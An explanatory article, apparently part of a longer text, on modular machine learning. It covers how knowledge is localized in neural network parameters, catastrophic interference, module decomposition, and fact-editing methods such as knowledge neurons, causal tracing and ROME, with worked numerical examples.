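# Modular Machine Learning: Localizing Parameters for Maintenance and Targeted Updates

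## What parameters do, and what it means to localize knowledge in them

Modular machine learning is the attempt to build or analyse neural networks so that a given fact, skill or data source depends on an identifiable set of the network's numbers. Engineers could then correct, replace or remove those numbers and leave the rest alone. Ordinary software can be maintained this way because programmers write it in parts. In a neural network, an automatic procedure sets the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, and the usual procedure reserves none of them for a particular purpose. Knowledge might still end up concentrated in particular places, but what that means depends on how these networks learn and compute.

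### Parameters and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. A language model takes text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Depending on the parameter values, the same function can give "France" a high probability after "Paris is located in" or produce nonsense.

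Training is the search for a good setting. It needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For language models this is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

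θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size. Hinton's *Connectionist Learning Procedures* describes the goal of such methods as changing the connection strengths until internal units come to represent important features of the task. The designer chooses the task and the loss, and the features result from training on them. Since the gradient has an entry for every parameter, one training sentence about Paris can change parameters throughout the network.

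Fine-tuning means taking more gradient steps from a finished model, usually on a smaller and narrower set of texts. A variant that trains far fewer numbers is the low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An engineer can later remove the adapter because W never changed. In post-training unlearning, developers use similar updates to make a finished model do badly on a forget set, the data whose effect they want gone, while still doing well on a retain set.

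### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks, or layers. For each token in the text the model keeps a running vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, that passes from layer to layer. (Researchers call it the residual stream.) Each block changes this vector twice, and both times by addition. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step:

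h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

So the running vector after layer 20 is the input vector plus everything the first twenty attention layers and twenty MLP layers have added.

Attention carries information between positions in the text. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each using weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for every token. To update the vector at "in", the last word of "Paris is located in", a head compares the query at "in" with the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the result by another weight matrix and adds it to the vector at "in". This can bring information derived from "Paris" to the position where the model predicts the country.

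The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the running vector into a longer one, the function σ suppresses some of its entries (a common choice sets the negative ones to zero), and W₂ returns the result to the original length; b₁ and b₂ are constants. A neuron, in the narrow sense, is one entry of this longer vector. Many researchers treat this arrangement as a store of keys and values. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which a neuron's weights in W₁ are the key, a pattern to which the neuron responds, and its weights in W₂ are the value, the vector that the layer adds when the neuron is active. In another version, the whole longer vector is the key, and no single neuron stores a fact by itself.

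*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized case in which the running vector at the word "Jordan" already carries features for "Michael" and "Jordan". W₁ responds to the two together, σ removes weak accidental responses, and W₂ adds the facts associated with Michael Jordan. For Paris, W₂ would add a vector that favours "France". Real networks are messier, but this case explains why people looking for facts usually start with MLP weights. MLP layers also hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

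After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the running vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a common variation, the mixture of experts, a layer has several MLPs side by side, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways a network can represent entities. In a local representation, each entity, such as Paris, has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Every connection then helps to store many items, so no single place holds a particular one. Hinton and his colleagues still expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this arrangement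 as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". If they were right, it may be feasible to find the part of a network that handles geography but not the part that holds Paris.

### Three meanings of "localized"

Suppose someone claims that a model's knowledge that Paris is in France is localized in layer 6. At least three different experiments could be the basis for that claim.

The fact may be *readable* at layer 6. A researcher collects the layer 6 vectors for many prompts about cities and fits a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the country from the vector. If the probe predicts "France" for prompts about Paris that it was not fitted on, layer 6 contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

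A fact may be *causally active* in a particular part of the model. To test this, a researcher runs the model on "Paris is located in" and saves the layer-6 vectors, then runs it on "Rome is located in" and overwrites the layer-6 vectors with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Italy to France, something in those vectors affects the answer. This is called activation patching. Causal tracing is a version of it that uses a deliberately garbled subject in place of "Rome". Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and checks whether "France" disappears.

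Or the fact may be *editable* there, meaning that the researcher can update only the weights of layer 6 until the model completes the sentence with, say, "Italy". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses two further checks. In this example, the first is whether the new answer carries over to a paraphrase such as "Paris is situated in", and the second is whether the model still places Marseille in France. The second measures specificity, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

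Only the editing experiment changes parameters. Probing and patching concern activations, the temporary numbers the model computes for one prompt and then discards. An engineer who wants to maintain a model needs knowledge to be localized in the editable sense, but the other two senses are easier to test, so it is always tempting to accept them as substitutes.

Decodability and causal effect are poor substitutes for each other. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images. Such a model treats each small patch of the image as a token and takes its answer from one extra token. In the final layer, probes on the object patches recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those vectors did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes found only weak traces of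 the count in the object patches, but copying one such vector from a two-object image into a one-object image flipped the answer from 1 to 2, even though the same object was already in that position. These results show that neither property implies the other, but a toy task provides little evidence of how often the two diverge in a large language model.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a similar case in a language model when comparing how Mistral-7B represents demographic groups with real survey answers. A probe on a single attention head, 128 numbers in all, came 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers did. The model contained the information but made little use of it in its output, since swapping the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their error.

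The senses of localization sometimes agree. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studied gender-associated features of writing style in a 28-layer model. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 5, and patching had its largest effect in layers 0 to 7. The agreement is loose, though, because patching layer 22 still had more than four-fifths of that effect on the output.

A layer's causal effect on an answer is also different from how easily an engineer can change the answer by editing that layer. This may be because transformer blocks add their outputs to a running sum. Suppose that layer 15 contributes most of the vector that favours "France". An engineer can still edit layer 6 to add a vector favouring "Italy" that is large enough to change the answer, though layer 15's contribution may still be there. Consistent with this, Hase and colleagues found that a standard method could rewrite answers in the model GPT-J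 at nearly every layer they tried, and that the size of a layer's causal effect was almost unrelated to how well the rewriting worked.

Benz and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the running vector at every layer of GPT-2 XL to see which token ranked highest at each depth. For "Elon Musk was born in", tokens related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17 that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. In this single example, the edit looks more like a new route to an answer than a correction of the old one.

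Being able to read a fact from a model's internal vectors also does not show where to edit. The running vector at layer 20 is a sum of forty contributions, so a probe that finds "France" there does not identify which weights put it there. Even a successful intervention can mislead about location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case in which edits to internal vectors at a candidate site looked like strong evidence for that site, although the localization had clearly failed.

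### The unit and the budget

"Layer 6" was an arbitrary choice of unit. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads, hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons and an unlimited number of directions, and the same fact can look concentrated in one kind of unit and scattered in another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys these options and describes the drawbacks of each. Layers are few enough to test one by one, but each does so many things that a positive result explains little. Neurons are also easy to list, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition). Sets of neurons are more flexible, but n neurons form 2ⁿ sets, which is too many to search exhaustively.

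A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons or coordinates, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. Directions often match human concepts better than neurons do, but their coefficients come from the researcher's fitting procedure and are not parameters of the model. To stop an MLP layer from adding anything along a direction d (a vector of length one), an engineer would replace W₂ with (I − ddᵀ)W₂, where I is the identity matrix, and do the same to b₂. This single operation changes nearly every number in W₂ if d has a component along every coordinate. A fact can therefore correspond to one direction even when no small set of weights is dedicated to it.

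Any localization claim also depends on its budget, the number of units it allows. All knowledge is trivially localized if the budget includes every parameter, and hardly any is if the budget is one neuron. Robbani's probe used one head (128 numbers), whereas the main causal test replaced all 32 heads of a layer together (4,096 numbers). An effect from replacing the whole layer doesn't show whether the probed head contributed to it.

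Small budgets also produce false negatives. When researchers ablate one attention head, the outputs of other heads sometimes change in ways that compensate, so a behaviour that survives ablation may still have depended on that head. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched one layer at a time and found no site that restored the correct answer. According to the paper, telling truly distributed processing from a local site that the method missed would require tests on spans of layers or on directions. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for combinations of layers instead. It found that computing a fact takes several necessary steps, often with layers skipped between them, and that more than one such path can produce the fact. It remains unclear whether the model uses the spare paths without intervention.

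Even after the unit and budget are fixed, the wording of a prompt can change where causal tracing locates a fact. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL. The trace pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third phrasing. They tried only a handful of facts, but the pattern recurred. A budget of nine layers, from 12 to 20, would cover all three phrasings, but a budget of one layer would not.

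## The argument for keeping each function in its own parameters

Suppose a language model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its developer can train a new model on better data, which is expensive, or fine-tune the existing one, which may disturb something else. The argument for modular machine learning starts from this choice:

1. Training a large model from the beginning costs too much to serve as a repair for single faults.
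2. Cheaper updates change weights that many abilities share, so repairing one behaviour can damage others.
3. If everything specific to a function lay in known weights, and nothing else used those weights, engineers could correct, replace, remove or test that function alone.
4. So it is worth finding such weights in finished models, or training models to have them.

Retraining is clearly expensive. Raffel (2023), in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, cites an estimate that training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, and complains that people typically use a released model as it is until a better one comes along. The statement about known weights is almost true by definition. People disagree about how much damage shared weights cause, and about a premise missing from the list, that the benefits of separating functions outweigh the drawbacks.

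### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers worked out half a century ago why a system's parts should be separable. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line (by repeatedly moving the first word to the end) and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. One design had a module for each step: input, rotation, sorting and output. These modules shared the stored text, which the program packed four characters to a machine word, so a programmer who changed the packing had to change every module. In the other design, only a storage module depended on the packing. The other modules got characters from it through function calls, so the programmer had to change only the storage module.

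Parnas argued that each module should hide from all the others one design decision that is likely to change. By that standard, the layers of a neural network are poor modules. They are processing steps, like the modules in Parnas's first design, whereas a maintainer wants to change a fact, a skill or a data source.

Parnas also noted that the two designs could produce identical programs once assembled. Programmers make their changes in the source text, where the parts are separate, and a tool can merge the parts afterwards so that the program runs fast. Neural networks mostly lack this second representation. Engineers run and modify the same weights, so the functions have to stay apart while the network runs, and any loss of efficiency is permanent. (A low-rank adapter is an exception, since an engineer can store BA separately and add it into W for speed.)

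The argument doesn't require complete separation, which is rare in complex systems. *Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes building language models from functional "bricks", cites Herbert Simon's 1962 work for the general idea of modularity. Simon described nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example was a building with good insulation between rooms but only thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. The rooms are nearly independent in the short run, but heat leaks between them, and after several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Similarly, in a network with nearly separate functions, one small update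 might stay local while the effects of thousands spread to other functions.

### Catastrophic interference

The classic evidence that shared weights cause damage is a 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen, described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with two. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and after 15 rounds the network could not answer any of them. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. By contrast, human volunteers who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then had to learn new adjectives for the same syllables, forgot the old pairs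 gradually.

French traces the forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalize to new inputs. One early remedy made the internal patterns sparse, with only a few units active for each input, so that the patterns for different inputs overlapped less. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn.

A tiny network that learns one block of sums and then another, without repeating the first, is weak evidence about a large language model. Two later findings in French's review also make the result look less severe. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, so part of the information had survived. When researchers first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain no longer caused catastrophic forgetting. Language models get far more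 preparation of this kind than any network of the 1990s did.

Milder interference still occurs. Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, note that fine-tuning can improve one class of behaviour while making another worse. They add that some of the lost ability may be suppressed rather than overwritten, because translating a prompt into another language recovers part of it. Users would still be worse off, but maintainers would be in a better position because the ability would still be in the weights.

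### Estimating the damage from one update

Gradients give an estimate of how much learning one task disturbs another. Let L_A be the loss on the task that the engineer is training and L_B the loss on some other task. A gradient step on A changes the weights by −η∇L_A. If the step is small, B's loss changes by about

ΔL_B ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Riemer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, use the sign of this product to tell two cases apart. A positive product means that learning A also improves B, which they call transfer. A negative one means interference.

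Suppose a network has only two weights, with ∇L_A = (2, 1), ∇L_B = (−1, 0) and η = 0.1. A gradient step on L_A changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). A's loss then changes by 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.5, and B's by (−1) × (−0.2) + 0 × (−0.1) = +0.2, so the step improves A and makes B worse.

If the engineer freezes the first weight and changes only the second, the update is (0, −0.1). B's loss stays the same, but A's falls by only 0.1, one-fifth of the reduction from updating both weights. Moving the second weight five times as far could make up the difference, but the formula may not hold for a change that large.

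It holds only for small steps because it treats each loss as a straight slope, and real losses curve. The next term in the estimate is

(η²/2) ∇L_Aᵀ H_B ∇L_A

where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, which describe how its slopes change from place to place. Suppose B's loss has a second derivative of 10 along the second weight. The confined update then raises B's loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05, even though B's gradient has a zero there. Moving that weight by 0.5 instead of 0.1 raises it by 1.25. A zero in the gradient means that B's loss is flat at the present setting. It doesn't mean that B makes no use of the weight.

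This matters in practice because training on B drives B's gradient towards zero for every weight. Just after a model has mastered B, the formula predicts that training on anything else will barely interfere with it, but later steps on A do the damage. French describes "weight cliffs", places in weight space where even a short move ruins earlier learning. An engineer can reapply the formula at every step with fresh gradients, but cannot use the first estimate to predict the result of a long fine-tuning run.

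B can also be protected without freezing weights. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a method that lets every weight change but restricts the direction of the change. If x is an input to a layer from the old task and ΔW is the total change to the layer's matrix, the new output is Wx + ΔWx, so the output stays the same exactly when ΔWx = 0. With x = (1, 1), a change of (0.3, −0.3) to a row of weights alters both weights but adds 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 to the output. In tests on a sequence of image-classification tasks, protecting more of the old input directions reduced interference and improved accuracy, so sharing weights does not make damage inevitable. But the method requires a record of the inputs to protect, and each protected direction leaves less room for new learning. It also doesn't identify which weights hold the old task, so although it helps with adding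 knowledge, it does little to help remove it.

### Containment and exclusivity

The maintenance argument works only if a set of weights S meets two conditions for a function F. *Containment* means that everything specific to F lies inside S, so removing S removes F. *Exclusivity* means that nothing else depends on S, so changing S harms nothing else.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, but it is hard to find one set of parameters that meets both. The set of all parameters contains every function, and a weight that the network never uses is trivially exclusive to any function. Containment applies only to what is "specific" to a function. A model needs grammar to state that Paris is in France, but it needs grammar for everything else too, so containment does not require the grammar to be in S.

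Chindemi and Grewe propose testing both conditions by ablating the weights behind a function, which should impair that function and leave unrelated ones largely intact. This is a rather lenient test of containment, because a network can fail every question about something and still retain much of what it learned, as the quick relearning in French's review shows. A stricter test would briefly retrain the ablated model on a few examples of F. If it relearns F much faster than a model that never learned F would learn it, part of F was outside S.

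The four maintenance jobs do not all need the same thing:

| Job | Containment | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a function | Not needed, since there is no old version to find | Not needed for the old weights, which stay fixed |
| Correcting it | Helpful, since leftovers can bring back the old answer | Needed |
| Replacing it | Needed, or the old and new versions both act | Needed |
| Removing it | Needed, or the function survives | Needed |

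Adding a module is the easiest job, but the new module adds its output to the same running vector as everything else, so it must have little effect on unrelated text. Correction can succeed without containment, at least on the surface, as the edit to Elon Musk's birthplace seems to have done. A replacement module has to read and write vectors in the form that the rest of the network uses.

Removing information depends most on containing it in its own parameters. A developer who wants private or dangerous information gone needs it to be absent from the model, not just overridden by a stronger signal.

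### From image classifiers to language models

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) applied the software idea to trained networks. They worked with small image classifiers, such as one that recognizes handwritten digits. To make a module for the digit 5, they ran training images of fives through the network and cut the connections of neurons that stayed inactive. The remaining network classified every image as a 5, so they restored some connections that respond to other digits. The resulting module could tell fives from everything else. In 9 of 16 networks, a full set of these modules was as accurate as the original. An engineer whose classifier is bad at recognizing fives could take the module for 5 from a better network and use it without retraining.

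These modules are exclusive because each has its own copy of the weights it uses. If a weight matters for both 3 and 5, changing one module's copy doesn't affect the other's, but the duplicate weights take up more space. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, instead designed their extraction method so that modules share as many weights as possible, which keeps the recombined network small. But a change to a shared weight then affects every module that uses it, so the modules are no longer exclusive.

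In a later paper, *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) use a real fault to show how removing a module differs from repairing it. Google Photos had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla, and Google responded by suppressing that label and several related ones. Pan and Rajan observe that an engineer could easily remove the gorilla module, but that this would not fix the faulty classification. Replacing the module with one from a network without the fault would fix it, if someone has such a network or can train a small one. Splitting the paper's larger image networks into modules reduced accuracy by 1.77%. Building a classifier from modules from different datasets reduced it by 7.63%, which suggests that parts from separately trained networks do not simply fit together.

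Classifiers are a favourable case because each class has its own output, which tells the engineer where to start, whereas a language model has no output reserved for the location of Paris. Later work from the same laboratory is closer to language. According to its summary, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse and replace?* (2026) shows that a translation model built on a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, can gain a new language through an added module. But adding a function is the one task that requires neither containment nor exclusivity.

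Raffel wants many contributors to improve a pretrained model together through small patches, as they do with the Python programming language. Since gradient steps usually change every parameter, even a minor change means distributing the whole model. If contributors could each update a different submodel, their changes would be small and would not conflict. He also suggests software-style version numbers, in which a "patch" release would change few parameters and guarantee no significant loss of performance on the tasks the model supports. Raffel and Kandpal later presented a version-control tool for this purpose in *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*. Testing is the weak point of the plan, as Raffel more or less admits. Programmers can often specify a program's correct output, but engineers must judge whether a model's behaviour is acceptable, which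 may require testing it on dozens of tasks. Modules would shorten that work only if engineers could trust exclusivity enough to skip testing everything else.

Separately trained modules can also be combined to handle cases for which no training data exist. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Guaraní, a South American language without annotated data for dependency parsing (working out the grammatical links between words). Researchers trained one module for the language and another for parsing, then used them together.

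The phrase "modular machine learning" sometimes has a broader meaning. *Modular Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a programme in which one part of a system separates the input into meaningful factors, another assembles a suitable network, and a third reasons with symbolic rules. Easier maintenance and updating of parameters is one of many expected benefits, along with fairness and fewer invented facts. Parnas might have objected that these three parts are again steps in the processing. A system with all three could still store its facts about Paris and Marseille in the same weights.

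### The benefits of sharing

If ∇L_B in the two-weight example were (1, 0) instead of (−1, 0), the full step on A would lower B's loss by 0.2, and freezing the first weight would prevent that gain. Separation stops updates to one function from helping another as well as from harming it. Riemer and colleagues state the trade-off generally: the potential for transfer is greatest when tasks share as many weights as possible, and the potential for interference is smallest when they share as few as possible. The early work on sparse patterns found the same trade-off. Networks with less overlap forgot less, but they also generalized worse to new examples and were worse at telling inputs apart.

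Critics conclude that a jointly trained model will outperform a modular one, because joint training allows functions to share parameters wherever sharing is useful. They can cite developers' practice as evidence. Researchers have proposed modular networks since at least the early 1990s, yet Pfeiffer and colleagues report that in 2023 developers still usually trained a fully shared model and added modules afterwards, if at all. Even Wang and colleagues, who favour modules, concede that their symbolic modules often reduce raw predictive performance on tasks that depend on a lot of data.

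The critics' conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Raffel notes that models trained on many tasks at once often perform worse than models trained on each task separately. In multilingual models, gradients from different languages conflict, a problem known as the curse of multilinguality, and one proposed remedy is to give each language its own module. Some sharing is also useless. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) links unnecessary interference between tasks to attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the attention regardless of the text's subject. Sharing weights also doesn't guarantee that a network reuses what it has learned. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite experiments in which networks tended not to reuse the same sub-network for similar subtasks.

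Defenders of modularity mostly reply that they accept some sharing of parameters. Pfeiffer and colleagues allow for modules that work alongside fully shared parameters, and Chindemi and Grewe say that useful sharing can stay as long as engineers can identify the weights linked to each function. They compare a network without such links to an electric motor in which every part contributes to every function, so that a mechanic cannot replace a worn bearing without retuning the whole machine. Their favoured design, the Vector Network, selects a few small components for each input and updates only those. In controlled tests on new combinations of familiar elements, its error was often lower than that of ordinary networks, sometimes by a factor of ten. This is some evidence that separable parts need not hurt performance, although Chindemi and Grewe grant that nobody has yet shown that individual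 components keep a stable role.

Modules can share a core and still keep their functions contained, because containment only requires the specific part of each function to be separate. But an update to the core can break every module that relies on it, so engineers become afraid to change it. If the core learned from the same data as a module, it may also have kept some of what the module was supposed to hold, and removing the module then removes less than the engineer thinks.

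The balance between sharing parameters and separating them probably differs from one function to another. A model can learn a person's birthplace almost independently of other facts, so storing it separately should reduce accuracy only slightly. Grammar and arithmetic are useful for almost every task, and a model that had to relearn them in each module would waste much of its training.

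## Locating a fact and rewriting it in one weight matrix

Simple facts, such as a person's birthplace, are a natural first target when looking for separable parameters in a trained model. The best-known way to change these facts is locate-then-edit. An engineer finds the part of the network that matters for a fact, works out what that part would have to output for the model to answer differently, and calculates a weight change that produces this output. The method grew out of the view that MLP layers act as key-value stores.

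### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Without its constants, the MLP formula is a sum over neurons:

MLP(h) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · h) vᵢ

Here kᵢ, the i-th row of W₁, is a neuron's key, and vᵢ, the i-th column of W₂, is its value.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, checked whether the keys and values of a trained model correspond to anything recognizable. They took a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer, picked 160 neurons at random, and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows. A pattern had to appear in only three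 of the 25 passages to count, which is a low bar, but together the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to find its highest-scoring token, then compared that token with the one that followed the neuron's top passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance.

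Single neurons also seldom determine what a layer adds. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. This makes it doubtful that one neuron could hold a fact, though a small group still might. The neuron-by-neuron view is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same equation.

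### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such groups in BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a text. For a prompt like "The capital of Ireland is __", they gave each MLP neuron a score:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is only a fraction α of that. For a single neuron the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability that the model would lose if someone switched the neuron off. Dai and colleagues kept the high-scoring neurons for each prompt, repeated this for about nine phrasings of the same fact, and discarded neurons that appeared for only a few of the phrasings.

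This left 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact on average. Dai and colleagues adjusted their cut-off until the average fell between two and five, so that number is weak evidence about BERT. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none.

Setting the neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The neurons therefore affect the model's answer, but the fact is not contained in these neurons alone, because the right answer kept 71% of its probability without them. To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the word vector of the old answer from the values of these neurons and added eight times the word vector of the new one. The new answer became the model's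 top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

Targeting whole relations worked better. Zeroing the values of the 20 neurons that turned up most often for places of birth doubled the model's perplexity on birthplaces but raised it by only 1% on other relations. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so higher is worse.) Doing the same for work locations raised perplexity by 141% on that relation and 10% on others, so some sets of neurons were more specific to their relation than others.

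### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked instead at which token and layer the model retrieves a fact. They used causal tracing, the version of activation patching that garbles the subject. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. Run the prompt normally and save all the internal vectors. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
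2. Run it again, adding random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the vector at one token and layer with the saved one, and let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Measure how much of the probability comes back.

In symbols,

tracing effect = p(o | s_noise, r, v) − p(o | s_noise, r)

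where o is the correct answer, r the relation, s_noise the noisy subject and v the restored vector. If restoring one vector raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, its effect would be 0.399. Repeating the last two steps for every token and layer gives a map of where restoration helps.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoration helped at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's output is computed there. It also helped at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points.

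To find out which components produce these vectors, they restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLP layers recovered 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention layers recovered 1.6. In another test, they restored an early vector but held the later MLP outputs at their noisy values. The early vector lost its effect, so it had apparently worked by giving the MLP layers the right input.

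Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers detect a subject and add the model's stored information about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. They also guessed that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well. The tracing evidence supports a band of about ten layers better than any particular one. In one exception, the model located the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric mainly from the word "Mitsubishi", although "Electric" comes last. The results also depend on the amount of noise. With one-third of the usual amount, the model barely lost the fact, so there was little to recover.

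### ROME: solving for the new weights

To test their account, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an editor that changes only the matrix W₂ of one MLP layer. ROME treats W₂ as a linear memory whose key is the whole vector k = σ(W₁h + b₁) and whose output is W₂k. From here on, W stands for W₂.

ROME first computes the key k\* for the subject. It runs the model on the subject's name preceded by various pieces of random text, then averages k at the last token of the name, because the preceding words slightly affect the vector.

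Next it needs a target output v\*. ROME freezes the weights, replaces the layer's output at that token with an adjustable vector z, and uses gradient descent to minimize

−log P_z(new answer | prompt) + D_KL(P_z ‖ P)

The first term rewards the new answer. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's predictions after a phrase like "The Space Needle is a" have moved from the original ones. This term is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower when the edit changes its city. The final z becomes v\*.

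The remaining task is to find a change Δ to the matrix such that (W + Δ)k\* = v\*. Many matrices satisfy this, and ROME chooses the one that disturbs the stored keys least. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already uses. The change adds Δk to the output for a key k, so the total disturbance is ‖ΔK‖², the sum of the squares of all the entries of ΔK. Writing r = v\* − Wk\* for the missing part of the output, the problem is

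minimize ½‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk\* = r

The standard method is to introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers and set the derivative of ½‖ΔK‖² − Λᵀ(Δk\* − r) with respect to Δ to zero. With C = KKᵀ, this gives

ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, and so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this into Δk\* = r gives Λ = r / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), and therefore

Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Nobody has a list of the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 vectors k that the model computed while processing Wikipedia text. Only the relative sizes of the entries in C matter, because any constant factor cancels.

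A toy layer with two-entry vectors shows the formula at work. Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum is (0, 1). An output of (1, 0) favours "Paris", and (0, 1) favours "Rome". The layer has both facts right if W is the identity matrix:

W = [1 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, set k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). Then r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). With one stored key along each axis, C is also the identity, so the formula reduces to Δ = r k\*ᵀ:

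Δ = [−1 0; 1 0] and W + Δ = [0 0; 1 1]

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it now maps the Eiffel Tower to Rome. It still sends the Colosseum's key, (0, 1), to (0, 1), because that key is orthogonal to the edited one and C is the identity.

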